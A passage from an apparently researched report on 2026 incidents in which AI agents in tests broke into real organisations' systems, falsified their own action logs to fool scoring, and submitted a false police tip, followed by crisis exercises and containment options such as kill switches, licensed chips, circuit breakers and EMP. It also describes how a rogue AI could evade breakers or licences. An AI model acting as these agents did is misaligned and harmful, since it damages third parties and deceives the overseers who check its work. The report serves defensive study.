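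METR's findings bear on how far people can rely on such monitors. At least 20% of the agents in its data showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify a small part of those records. In every case METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scoring, not a human reader. They also made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed the scorer would not read it. A system that wanted to escape human attention would have good reason to disguise its reasoning.

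Although the agents were so open, the reviewers had trouble following them. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their automated search for falsified records missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Few outside investigators could afford that, and an official inquiry into a larger incident would need a larger budget.

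### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the British government's AISI found that its own tests had gone wrong. The agents were supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and AISI had given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to measure what they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action by the agents against real people and organisations.

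The activity ran from 25 to 28 July, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, in Infosecurity Magazine, says AISI noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems on the last day. AISI opened an investigation within an hour, Cyber Daily reported. It also declared an incident, ended the tests and quarantined the systems involved, according to the legal news service Out-Law. AISI published its findings on 4 August.

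It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in one case an agent submitted malicious code to a software project and the human developer refused it. The developer stopped the agent by properly carrying out a routine review of a proposed change.

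AISI's response on 28 July looks much better than OpenAI's in June and July. The institute treated an oddity in its network traffic as an incident straight away and stopped the tests before it had a full explanation. It also had the advantages of running far fewer agents and having read about OpenAI's experience only days earlier.

That experience did not prevent the incident. The unsanctioned activity started four days after OpenAI's announcement, during a test in which the agents had open internet access and, it seems, nobody was watching them in real time. AISI now plans to add real-time monitoring and tighter controls on what its agents can reach. It also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

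Three days is still a long time for an agent to act against strangers. The agents failed to do any damage more because of their targets, and perhaps luck, than because of the people running the test.

### What Anthropic found in its records

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic looked for similar incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic began on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic said the earliest dated from April.

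In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of tests that the AI agents doing the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

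In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. Claude was following its instructions as far as it could tell, at least at first, so these cases are less alarming than OpenAI's as evidence of misalignment. They are more alarming as evidence about detection, because Anthropic took about seven months to learn that Claude had broken into a real organisation's computers in January.

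On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes further cases that the company considers much less severe. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data, and submitted forms on real websites when it should have stopped. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

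The best-known case took place on 18 July, after Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's form as though it were a witness, writing that it remembered someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that Claude's instructions had not ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was making up sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

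The site marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found the submission after 72 days, on 28 September, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police, who had not known about it, called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

Anthropic ended the test that produced the tip and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is blunt, but it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the next problem in time. The drawback is that a developer that never tests its models on the real internet will know less about how they behave there.

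### Who noticed, and how quickly

| Incident | Start | Noticed | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, noticed by the victim | 11 July | By 13 July | About 2 days | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring |
| The same break-in, traced by OpenAI to its own agents | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alert about OpenAI's own network, then stolen credentials |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | Unusual data transfers leaving AISI's systems |
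| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | Anthropic found it, and the police had not noticed |
| Earliest known break-in by Claude | January | August | About 7 months | Anthropic was gathering records for METR |

People noticed an agent's behaviour within days when it disturbed a monitored network, but behaviour that left a trace only in the agent's own records could go unnoticed for months. The false tip was sent through a single form on a public website, which looks like ordinary traffic, so a monitor designed to catch escapes and break-ins might not have flagged it even if it had been running.

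Outsiders played a large part in the discoveries. Hugging Face found the attack on its own systems before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and METR's request for records led to the discovery of the January case. Publishing an incident therefore seems to be one of the more effective ways to find others, and companies that don't publish theirs deprive everyone else of that help.

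The people who limited the damage were mostly doing their ordinary jobs, including a security team at the company under attack and a developer checking code. None of them had been told that an AI company's agents might turn up. In Philadelphia, a spam filter was enough. This supports the argument that good ordinary security provides much of the defense needed. But no victim could switch off the agents at their source. Hugging Face could only shut them out of its own systems. Only OpenAI could stop them altogether, but it did not yet know that it needed to, and they spent another six days attacking its network.

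### How far the evidence goes

These are a handful of incidents from one year, and they are part of a larger pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying their users, breaking out of tests or faking results. Nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered, and finding them would raise the average time to detection.

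Most of what is known about the human response comes from the organisations that made the mistakes. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but CrowdStrike did so as part of a group of experts assisting OpenAI's lawyers. Hugging Face's account agrees with OpenAI's on the dates of the attack, but Hugging Face could not see what OpenAI's staff knew in May or June. METR has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's own review. METR says its report mentions every important removal, but admits that it made some judgement calls partly to keep companies willing to invite outsiders in.

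The agents also had weaker safeguards than customers get. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software from its public products, and found that these could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Incidents like this should therefore be rarer in everyday use, but someone who wanted a dangerous agent could leave those protections out.

The main limit of these incidents as evidence is the agents' goals. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a better test score, and Claude was mostly trying to finish a task. They had no plan to take control or to outlast the people in charge of them, and they made little effort to hide from those people. A capable AI that meant to escape would avoid crashing a service or triggering the same alarm twice, and it might wait months between steps. People would therefore probably take longer to notice such a system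 than they took to notice the agents in 2026. Monitoring has improved since then, but agents have also become more capable.

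## Crisis exercises with officials

Engineers and security staff handled the incidents of 2026, and most of their decisions affected only their own organisations. In a larger attack, ministers and heads of agencies might have to decide whether to cut off a region's electricity or accuse another country. No government has had to make such decisions about a rogue AI, so the best evidence of how officials would make them comes from crisis exercises.

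Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* describes the basic format, in which a facilitator presents a scenario to a roomful of people and talks them through what they would do, without anyone touching a real system. Companies often rehearse their response to ransomware attacks this way. Designers of those exercises can copy real attacks, but designers of an exercise about a rogue AI have to invent most of the scenario.

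Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that games are useful when researchers don't yet know which factors matter or how they affect each other. They also expect American policy on very advanced AI to develop mostly through crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for governments to deal with them all in advance. An exercise lets officials find out before a crisis what they would want to have ready.

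### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The researchers, all at RAND, ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with a different group each time. Each run took two hours, and the players did not have to prepare. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the heads of departments and agencies who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Players represented the interests of their assigned departments but did not have to imitate the people who held the posts.

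In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on computer-controlled machines, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there were reports of similar attacks in other countries. The players had to advise the president although nobody knew who was responsible.

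In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. Nobody was directing them, and they did not communicate or reveal what they wanted.

Fifty people took part, but only 17 were current or former government officials.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
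|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Eleven of the 17 officials were in the fourth run, the only one without analysts. The third run had one official and nine junior analysts. Any agreement that Smith and colleagues report across all four runs therefore partly reflects what policy researchers think a government should do.

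### The attribution problem

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act quickly to stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

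A government can't easily do all of these at once. Sending forces towards Taiwan would make it very hard to ask China for close cooperation on the same day. Even after they knew the truth, the players wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos. They also wanted a private channel with China, set up before any crisis, for coordinating a response to a rogue AI.

In the scenario, the players got their answer after a week. The designers chose that delay, but it looks realistic, since Hugging Face took a week after shutting out the agents that attacked it to learn, with OpenAI's help, whose they were. Attribution could take much longer if the evidence was in a hostile country, or if the AI planted false clues, as human hackers have done. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that pointed to North Korea, although the American and British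 governments later blamed Russia. If the number of copies of the agents doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many after a week.

The players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures would let responders start containing the attack while investigators were still working out who had caused it. They would still carry some risk, because isolating a healthy data centre could disrupt hospitals that were using it.

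RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven later games with no rogue AI, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China stirred up American anger about AI and then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to work out who was responsible in time for the answer to be useful. Better tools for analysing AI models would only partly solve this, since investigators would still have to separate genuine protest from a foreign campaign.

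### What the players lacked

In every run of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted that the government could. They did not know which robots and control systems were in use across the country or which were vulnerable. When they tried to decide what infrastructure to disconnect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too general for choosing specific facilities, such as individual pumping stations.

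They would also have needed help from the companies that make and run the machines, many of which are abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, because an AI that had taken over the software might ignore a remote command. Two groups discussed what such switches would mean for security and civil rights. A switch that can stop every delivery robot in a city would be useful to a hacker or to a government facing a protest.

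In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI, but nobody was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Many players said existing capabilities were not good enough for an attack like this one, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to organise any response.

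The players' main requests were for things that would have to exist before the attack:

- They wanted people who could quickly study an unfamiliar AI model, judge how dangerous it was, help trace it and develop countermeasures.
- They wanted critical infrastructure that could survive the attack, with secure communications and backups for services such as finance, food and health care.
- They wanted a detailed plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down.

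Players were unsure where the first group of people should work. Many noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need an agreement with AI developers rather than a team of its own. In every run, at least some players thought the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. Even with AI's help, players would still have had to make the choices they found hardest, such as whether to treat China as an enemy or an ally.

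Two groups also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that crowds would wreck equipment that responders needed.

### Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

Three later exercises involved more officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes these sessions, which RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila developed for the German, Dutch and French governments. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a national cabinet. The format was similar to Robot Insurgency's, with two turns and a crisis that changed between them.

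The threat was different because people were behind the attacks. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but this didn't help against copies of the new model on criminals' own computers. Copies of a rogue AI would pose the same problem.

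The Europeans found it harder than the Americans to tell whether they were in a crisis. The Americans faced 26 deaths and nationwide disruption, whereas AI-assisted crime can grow for months without any single attack that forces a government to act. The Europeans spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding, and afterwards they wanted thresholds, agreed in advance, for when an AI incident becomes a national emergency. OpenAI's on-call staff had the same difficulty recognising a crisis in June 2026.

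The two sets of players also needed different information. The Americans wanted to know who had attacked them. The Europeans knew which model the criminals were using, but could not tell how dangerous it was without relying on its developer, which had an interest in playing down the risk. They wanted independent experts who could test models for the government. The Americans made a similar request for rapid AI analysis, but were more inclined to get it from the companies.

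The players agreed on most other points. The Europeans found that nobody had made a basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. They thought international cooperation was necessary but that negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. They debated whether to share intelligence only with close allies or also with possible adversaries, much as the Americans had to decide how far to trust China. They were clearer about communication, and preferred to give specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk rather than issue a general warning or stay silent.

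### Other exercises on loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025 that began with much less certainty. Participants first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have developed AGI. They played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments such as China's.

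One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and it seemed impossible to him to write one that would cover every threat. That is a fair objection to the detailed plan that RAND's players wanted, since a plan for one kind of attack might be useless for the next. A shorter plan could still specify who may order a data centre offline and how to reach its owner, which responders would need to know in most scenarios.

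The Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials. They discussed possible futures but did not act out a crisis. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises the results. In the worst of these futures, one or more superintelligent AI systems escape human control. The report recommends ways to detect such a system early, and emergency plans that countries would carry out at the same time, from isolating or destroying one data centre to shutting down much of the internet.

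Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider prevention far safer than this kind of response, partly because a young rogue superintelligence might talk people out of acting. But their scenario already assumed that it would most likely be too late once a system could outthink humanity. The workshop therefore adds little evidence to the dispute between Bengio and people who think defenders would come too late, though its list of preparations is useful.

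### Invented opponents and willing players

The same problem affects Robot Insurgency's most pessimistic finding. The players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the designers had decided that the agents would already be all over the world. They would presumably have been more hopeful if the agents had been in three data centres. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts loss-of-control scenarios into eight types, according to whether access to the AI is concentrated or spread out, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has been improving itself. RAND tried one scenario four times, with small changes.

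Its scenario also skipped the period before the disaster. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), researchers who study loss of control say it would probably happen the way Hemingway described going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." Officials might do the most good during the gradual part, but an exercise that opens with 26 deaths can't show whether they would notice it.

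RAND's AI could not react to the players either. The second turn was the same whatever they recommended in the first, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether isolating a data centre or attacking the agents would work. Other designers have tried to make the opponent more active. *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk* is a first-hand account of a game based on *AI 2027*, in which one participant played the rogue AI. In a July 2026 war game for members of Congress, an AI agent simulated Chinese cyberattacks, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. A responsive opponent can exploit the flaws in a plan, but a person playing a superintelligence is limited to human intelligence.

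Players also know that nobody will lose electricity because of what they say, so they may recommend a drastic shutdown more readily than a real cabinet would, or take the question less seriously. The exercise lasts two hours, while a real emergency could last for weeks and exhaust the people in charge. Players also bring their own beliefs about AI. In another RAND series, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took "AGI" to mean.

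More runs with more people would help with some of this. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, held ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus designed with AI. That many sessions can show which requests recur and which came from one persuasive person, but they can't make the invented virus, or an invented rogue AI, more realistic.

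AI companies would hold many of the controls in a real emergency, but they had no separate role in Robot Insurgency. Anthropic, OpenAI and others run their own exercises, working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages power, water or financial systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. OpenAI told Axios, which broke the story, that its teams discuss a range of scenarios without treating any as inevitable. If companies and officials rehearse separately, neither learns how long the other would take to answer.

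Exercises are much better evidence about how prepared officials are than about how an AI would behave. A former deputy secretary probably knows whether the department had a plan for a rogue AI, but not how fast one would spread. Although players in the American and European exercises faced different threats, they lacked much the same things: independent technical advice, knowledge of which systems were exposed, a way to get companies and other governments to act quickly, and a plan. Some players, particularly the junior analysts, may have been unaware of plans that existed. But a plan that senior officials haven't heard of would be of little use in the first hours of an attack.

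It is harder to establish whether having these things would make a response succeed. Brian Donohue, a security researcher whom Hurley interviewed, complains that many companies end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with nothing to measure at the end. Smith and colleagues had less need to measure results because they were trying to find out what officials would ask for. They are considering further runs in which players can trace the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. If they also recorded how long each group took to agree on its first step, they could begin to test whether the preparations officials ask for would make them faster.

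## Technical assessments of ways to stop a rogue AI

In crisis exercises, officials wanted to attack the rogue AI but did not know which methods would work. Engineers and policy researchers have assessed many methods, from halting a single program to disabling electronics across a continent. The larger measures reach more copies of the AI but also do more collateral damage.

### Stopping one agent

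The smallest step is to halt an agent and revoke its credentials, the passwords and keys that let it use other systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product called Agent Kill Switch, from the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft. An operator can stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. Usually the only harm is an unfinished task.

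The operator has to know which agent to stop. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. According to Axios, the monitor caught eight attacks every time and never caught 20 others. Newer monitors are probably better. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even with a good alert, a human reviewer needs time to assess the evidence, authority to intervene and some way to change the outcome.

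MuleSoft says its kill order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, which is plausible if the agent relies on credentials its operator issued. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had created administrator accounts and collected other people's passwords, which would still have worked after OpenAI revoked the original credentials. A copy running on a stolen server might not need anything from its former operator.

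### Stopping a model everywhere its developer runs it

Developers can also stop every copy of a model running on their own machines. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to maintain that ability. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists what they would have to be able to do: refuse new requests, cut off users, block suspicious accounts, reduce the model's computing power, disable a single capability, and shut the model down completely. They might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version, which would make a shutdown less disruptive for customers.

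These abilities would have helped OpenAI, which took ten days to find and stop every version of the model family behind the Hugging Face attack. But the bill might not have applied, because the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. In late November it was still in committee.

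In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion. He also worries that companies would do only the legal minimum. These are better arguments against relying on a government order than against having the switch, because a developer needs to be able to stop its own model whoever decides to do so. The switch would not, however, stop copies of the model on other people's computers.

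A full shutdown is also more than some emergencies require. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that switching off a whole chip disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes chips that run AI at full speed until someone needs to slow it down. For a few days, slowing down an AI that copies itself could work almost as well as stopping it. Suppose the number of copies doubles every 6 hours, a rate limited by the chips' speed. Running the chips at a tenth of their normal speed would stretch the doubling time to 60 hours. After three days, one copy would have become about two instead of 4,096.

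### Shutting a data centre

If responders can't trust the software controls, they can cut the power. They have to disconnect both the main and backup supplies, because data centres are built to run through blackouts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers cutting the power as a way for a country to prove that it has stopped using its AI chips. Outsiders could check by measuring how much power the building draws, or possibly by detecting its heat from a distance.

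Shutting down a data center to stop an AI would also take everything else in the building offline, which could include a bank's records or a hospital's booking system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends keeping AI chips apart from other important computing. Staff could also unplug only the AI chips, but they would need to know which machines had those chips and be confident that the AI had not spread to the others.

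Shutting down one data centre may not be enough to stop a rogue AI. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too big to contain in one data centre will rarely be confined to two or three, because it will probably involve many cooperating agents or widely scattered copies. Responders might have to go from closing one data centre to closing dozens, with little in between.

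### Chips that need a licence to run

Other governments may be unable to shut down a data centre in an uncooperative country, so some researchers want chips that work only with permission. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from working unless the chip had an up-to-date licence from its manufacturer or a regulator.

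The licence has to expire because a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a signal telling it to stop. Refusing to renew the licence stops the chip without sending it anything. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls expiring licences the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. They should also work against a rogue AI that has taken over a data centre's network connection, unless the AI can forge licences or disable the module.

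The length of the licence determines how fast the switch works. If chips renew their licences once a week, a rogue AI could keep running for up to seven days after the authorities stop issuing them, and an AI that doubles every day could multiply 128-fold in that time. Daily licences would cut the delay to at most a day, but then a one-day fault at the licensing office could stop chips all over the world, including the ones running defensive AI. Anyone who stole the keys that sign the licences could keep a rogue AI running, and losing the keys would be about as bad as a permanent fault.

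Much of the technology needed to restrict the use of AI chips already exists in less demanding applications. CNAS gives the example of the iPhone, whose chips help block unauthorised apps. But manufacturers don't usually design such features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading companies could do the necessary work in 18 months to four years. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more resistant design, in which thousands of small security blocks across a chip each check for permission, so defeating one isn't enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

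Nobody has yet built chip-based enforcement for general use. Ansari reviewed 20 proposed hardware controls in April 2026 and found that enforcement built into chips was among the least mature. He cites an estimate that development and widespread deployment would take five and a half to eight years in total, including four years for deployment. During that time, chip manufacturing may spread to more countries, making it harder to get every manufacturer to agree.

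Ansari argues that chips need to show evidence of tampering, as the seals used by nuclear inspectors do, but need not be tamper-proof. This makes sense for a treaty, under which inspectors can check the chips later and a government that cheated will face consequences. It is much less useful in an emergency, when the evidence would come after the AI had used the chip. However, a rogue AI usually could not physically open a chip itself, so it might find the module harder to defeat than a smuggler would.

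The Chip Security Act, the legislation closest to passing, would only require chipmakers to track where their advanced processors are. On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out that the Act would not let anyone disable a chip found where it should not be. One of the Act's sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate.

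Knowing where the machines are would still help defenders, since players in RAND's exercise did not know where to find the ones they wanted to stop. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia says its tracking tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and that it will now require some overseas cloud companies to use it. But neither tracking nor licences would do much about a model small enough to run on ordinary graphics cards or on chips sold before the rules took effect.

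### Automatic circuit breakers

Each of these steps takes time if a person has to order it. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, which stock exchanges have used for decades.

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9%, but the American market-wide circuit breaker never tripped because its lowest threshold was a 10% fall. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had a more sensitive breaker on its main S&P 500 futures contract, which stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. The pause had interrupted the feedback between trading programs and given buyers time to return.

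Individual shares traded on other exchanges without such a pause, and some kept collapsing for several minutes. A few sold for one cent. Regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares and lowered the first market-wide threshold to 7%. A breaker may therefore do little, even if the idea is sound, when its threshold is wrong or it covers only part of a connected system.

Nuclear reactors have a similar emergency shutdown, called a scram, which inserts control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods up, so a power failure makes them drop. Gruetzemacher wants AI circuit breakers to fail safely too, so that the AI systems disconnect if someone compromises the breaker.

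An emergency shutdown, or scram, stops a nuclear reactor's chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but three melted down after the tsunami knocked out power to their cooling systems. AI operators would also have work to do after a circuit breaker shut their systems down, which is why Gruetzemacher suggests restarting the systems in a restricted "safe mode" while people look for the cause.

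Inside a company, an AI circuit breaker might limit how many decisions a group of agents can make per minute or stop them at a checkpoint until a person approves. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a slower version that still depends on staff. At the national level, a breaker might split networks into separate parts when AI systems behave abnormally. Gruetzemacher thinks breakers could be introduced now with fairly little political difficulty, because governments already accept them in markets, power grids and reactors.

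An adversarial AI could learn a circuit breaker's threshold and stay just below it, or trip the breaker on purpose to cause disruption. If the breaker reset quickly, the AI could also wait for it to reset. Breakers are still worth having because they might catch a careless or hurried adversary, but people would also need a defense that is harder to evade.

### Escalation in three classes

The increasingly severe measures that Gruetzemacher recommends against an adversary form a ladder, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy, and each step needs approval from a higher level. He sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption they justify:

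| Class | Disruption the incident justifies | Circuit breakers for an accident | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, closing a single facility | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, limits on computing | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, joint action with other countries |
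| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries, cutting links across borders | Shutting down power and production, at the price of catastrophic damage |

On this scale, the attack on Hugging Face was Class 0, since OpenAI could stop the agents on its own machines. Containing a more widespread AI would mean shutting down what it needs to survive. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity, ordered roughly from least to most harmful to people if shut down.

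His suggested rule for choosing a class is to wait until the incident has done about as much damage as the response would. This keeps officials from blacking out a country over a minor attack, but taken literally, it would make them act too late against anything that grows exponentially. If damage doubles every day and the response takes three days to carry out, the damage will grow to eight times the threshold in that time. A better rule would compare the damage the response would cause with the damage officials expect if they wait.

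Gruetzemacher says Class 2 measures also require approval from the highest political level and extremely high confidence that the threat is real, and he admits that such confidence may not come quickly. He raises the possibility of protocols that would take effect by default if responders couldn't reach the people who control the infrastructure. A rogue AI that could imitate such a breakdown in communications might then trigger the protocols and cause a national blackout without having to attack the power stations.

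His framework deliberately leaves out how people would detect a rogue AI and verify that it is rogue. That is a large omission, because OpenAI's staff in June 2026 and the European players in 2025 and 2026 had trouble with those steps. It also barely covers how countries would agree to act together, a gap that Gruetzemacher lists among its main limitations.

### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

The most drastic measures would try to reach a rogue AI everywhere at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, examines three such measures. It considers only those that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and it assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is an imminent threat to humanity. Vermeer told Vox that people suggest "wild options" for such an emergency without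 considering whether they would work.

The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could burn out electronics over a wide area. But the strongest part of the pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere needs an unknown period to recover after each one.

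Nobody knows how many computers an electromagnetic pulse would destroy. A windowless building with metal walls would cut the pulse's strength tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Power lines are more exposed, so the attack might stop an AI mainly by cutting off its electricity. It would also cut off power to hospitals, water pumps and the people fighting the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, the attack could leave it in a stronger position than its opponents.

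Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. Even a country that believed the American explanation might not accept the destruction of its own power grid. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option. If responders know where the AI is running, they can cut power to that cluster of data centres or that region instead. If they don't know, they can't tell whether the pulse would reach it.

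### Shutting down the internet

The second option is to disrupt the internet, which a rogue AI would use to copy itself and coordinate its copies. Engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts fail, so it has no central switch. Vermeer considers three ways to disrupt it: stopping the big network companies from passing on traffic, disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the places where networks meet.

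Many of the biggest network companies are outside the United States, so the American government could not easily order them to stop carrying traffic. It would have more influence over the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's central servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep copies of the address list, so if the servers were shut down, most lookups would start to fail only after about a day. If the number of copies of the AI doubled every six hours, there would be 16 times as many by then. The AI could also store the addresses it needed and ignore the naming system.

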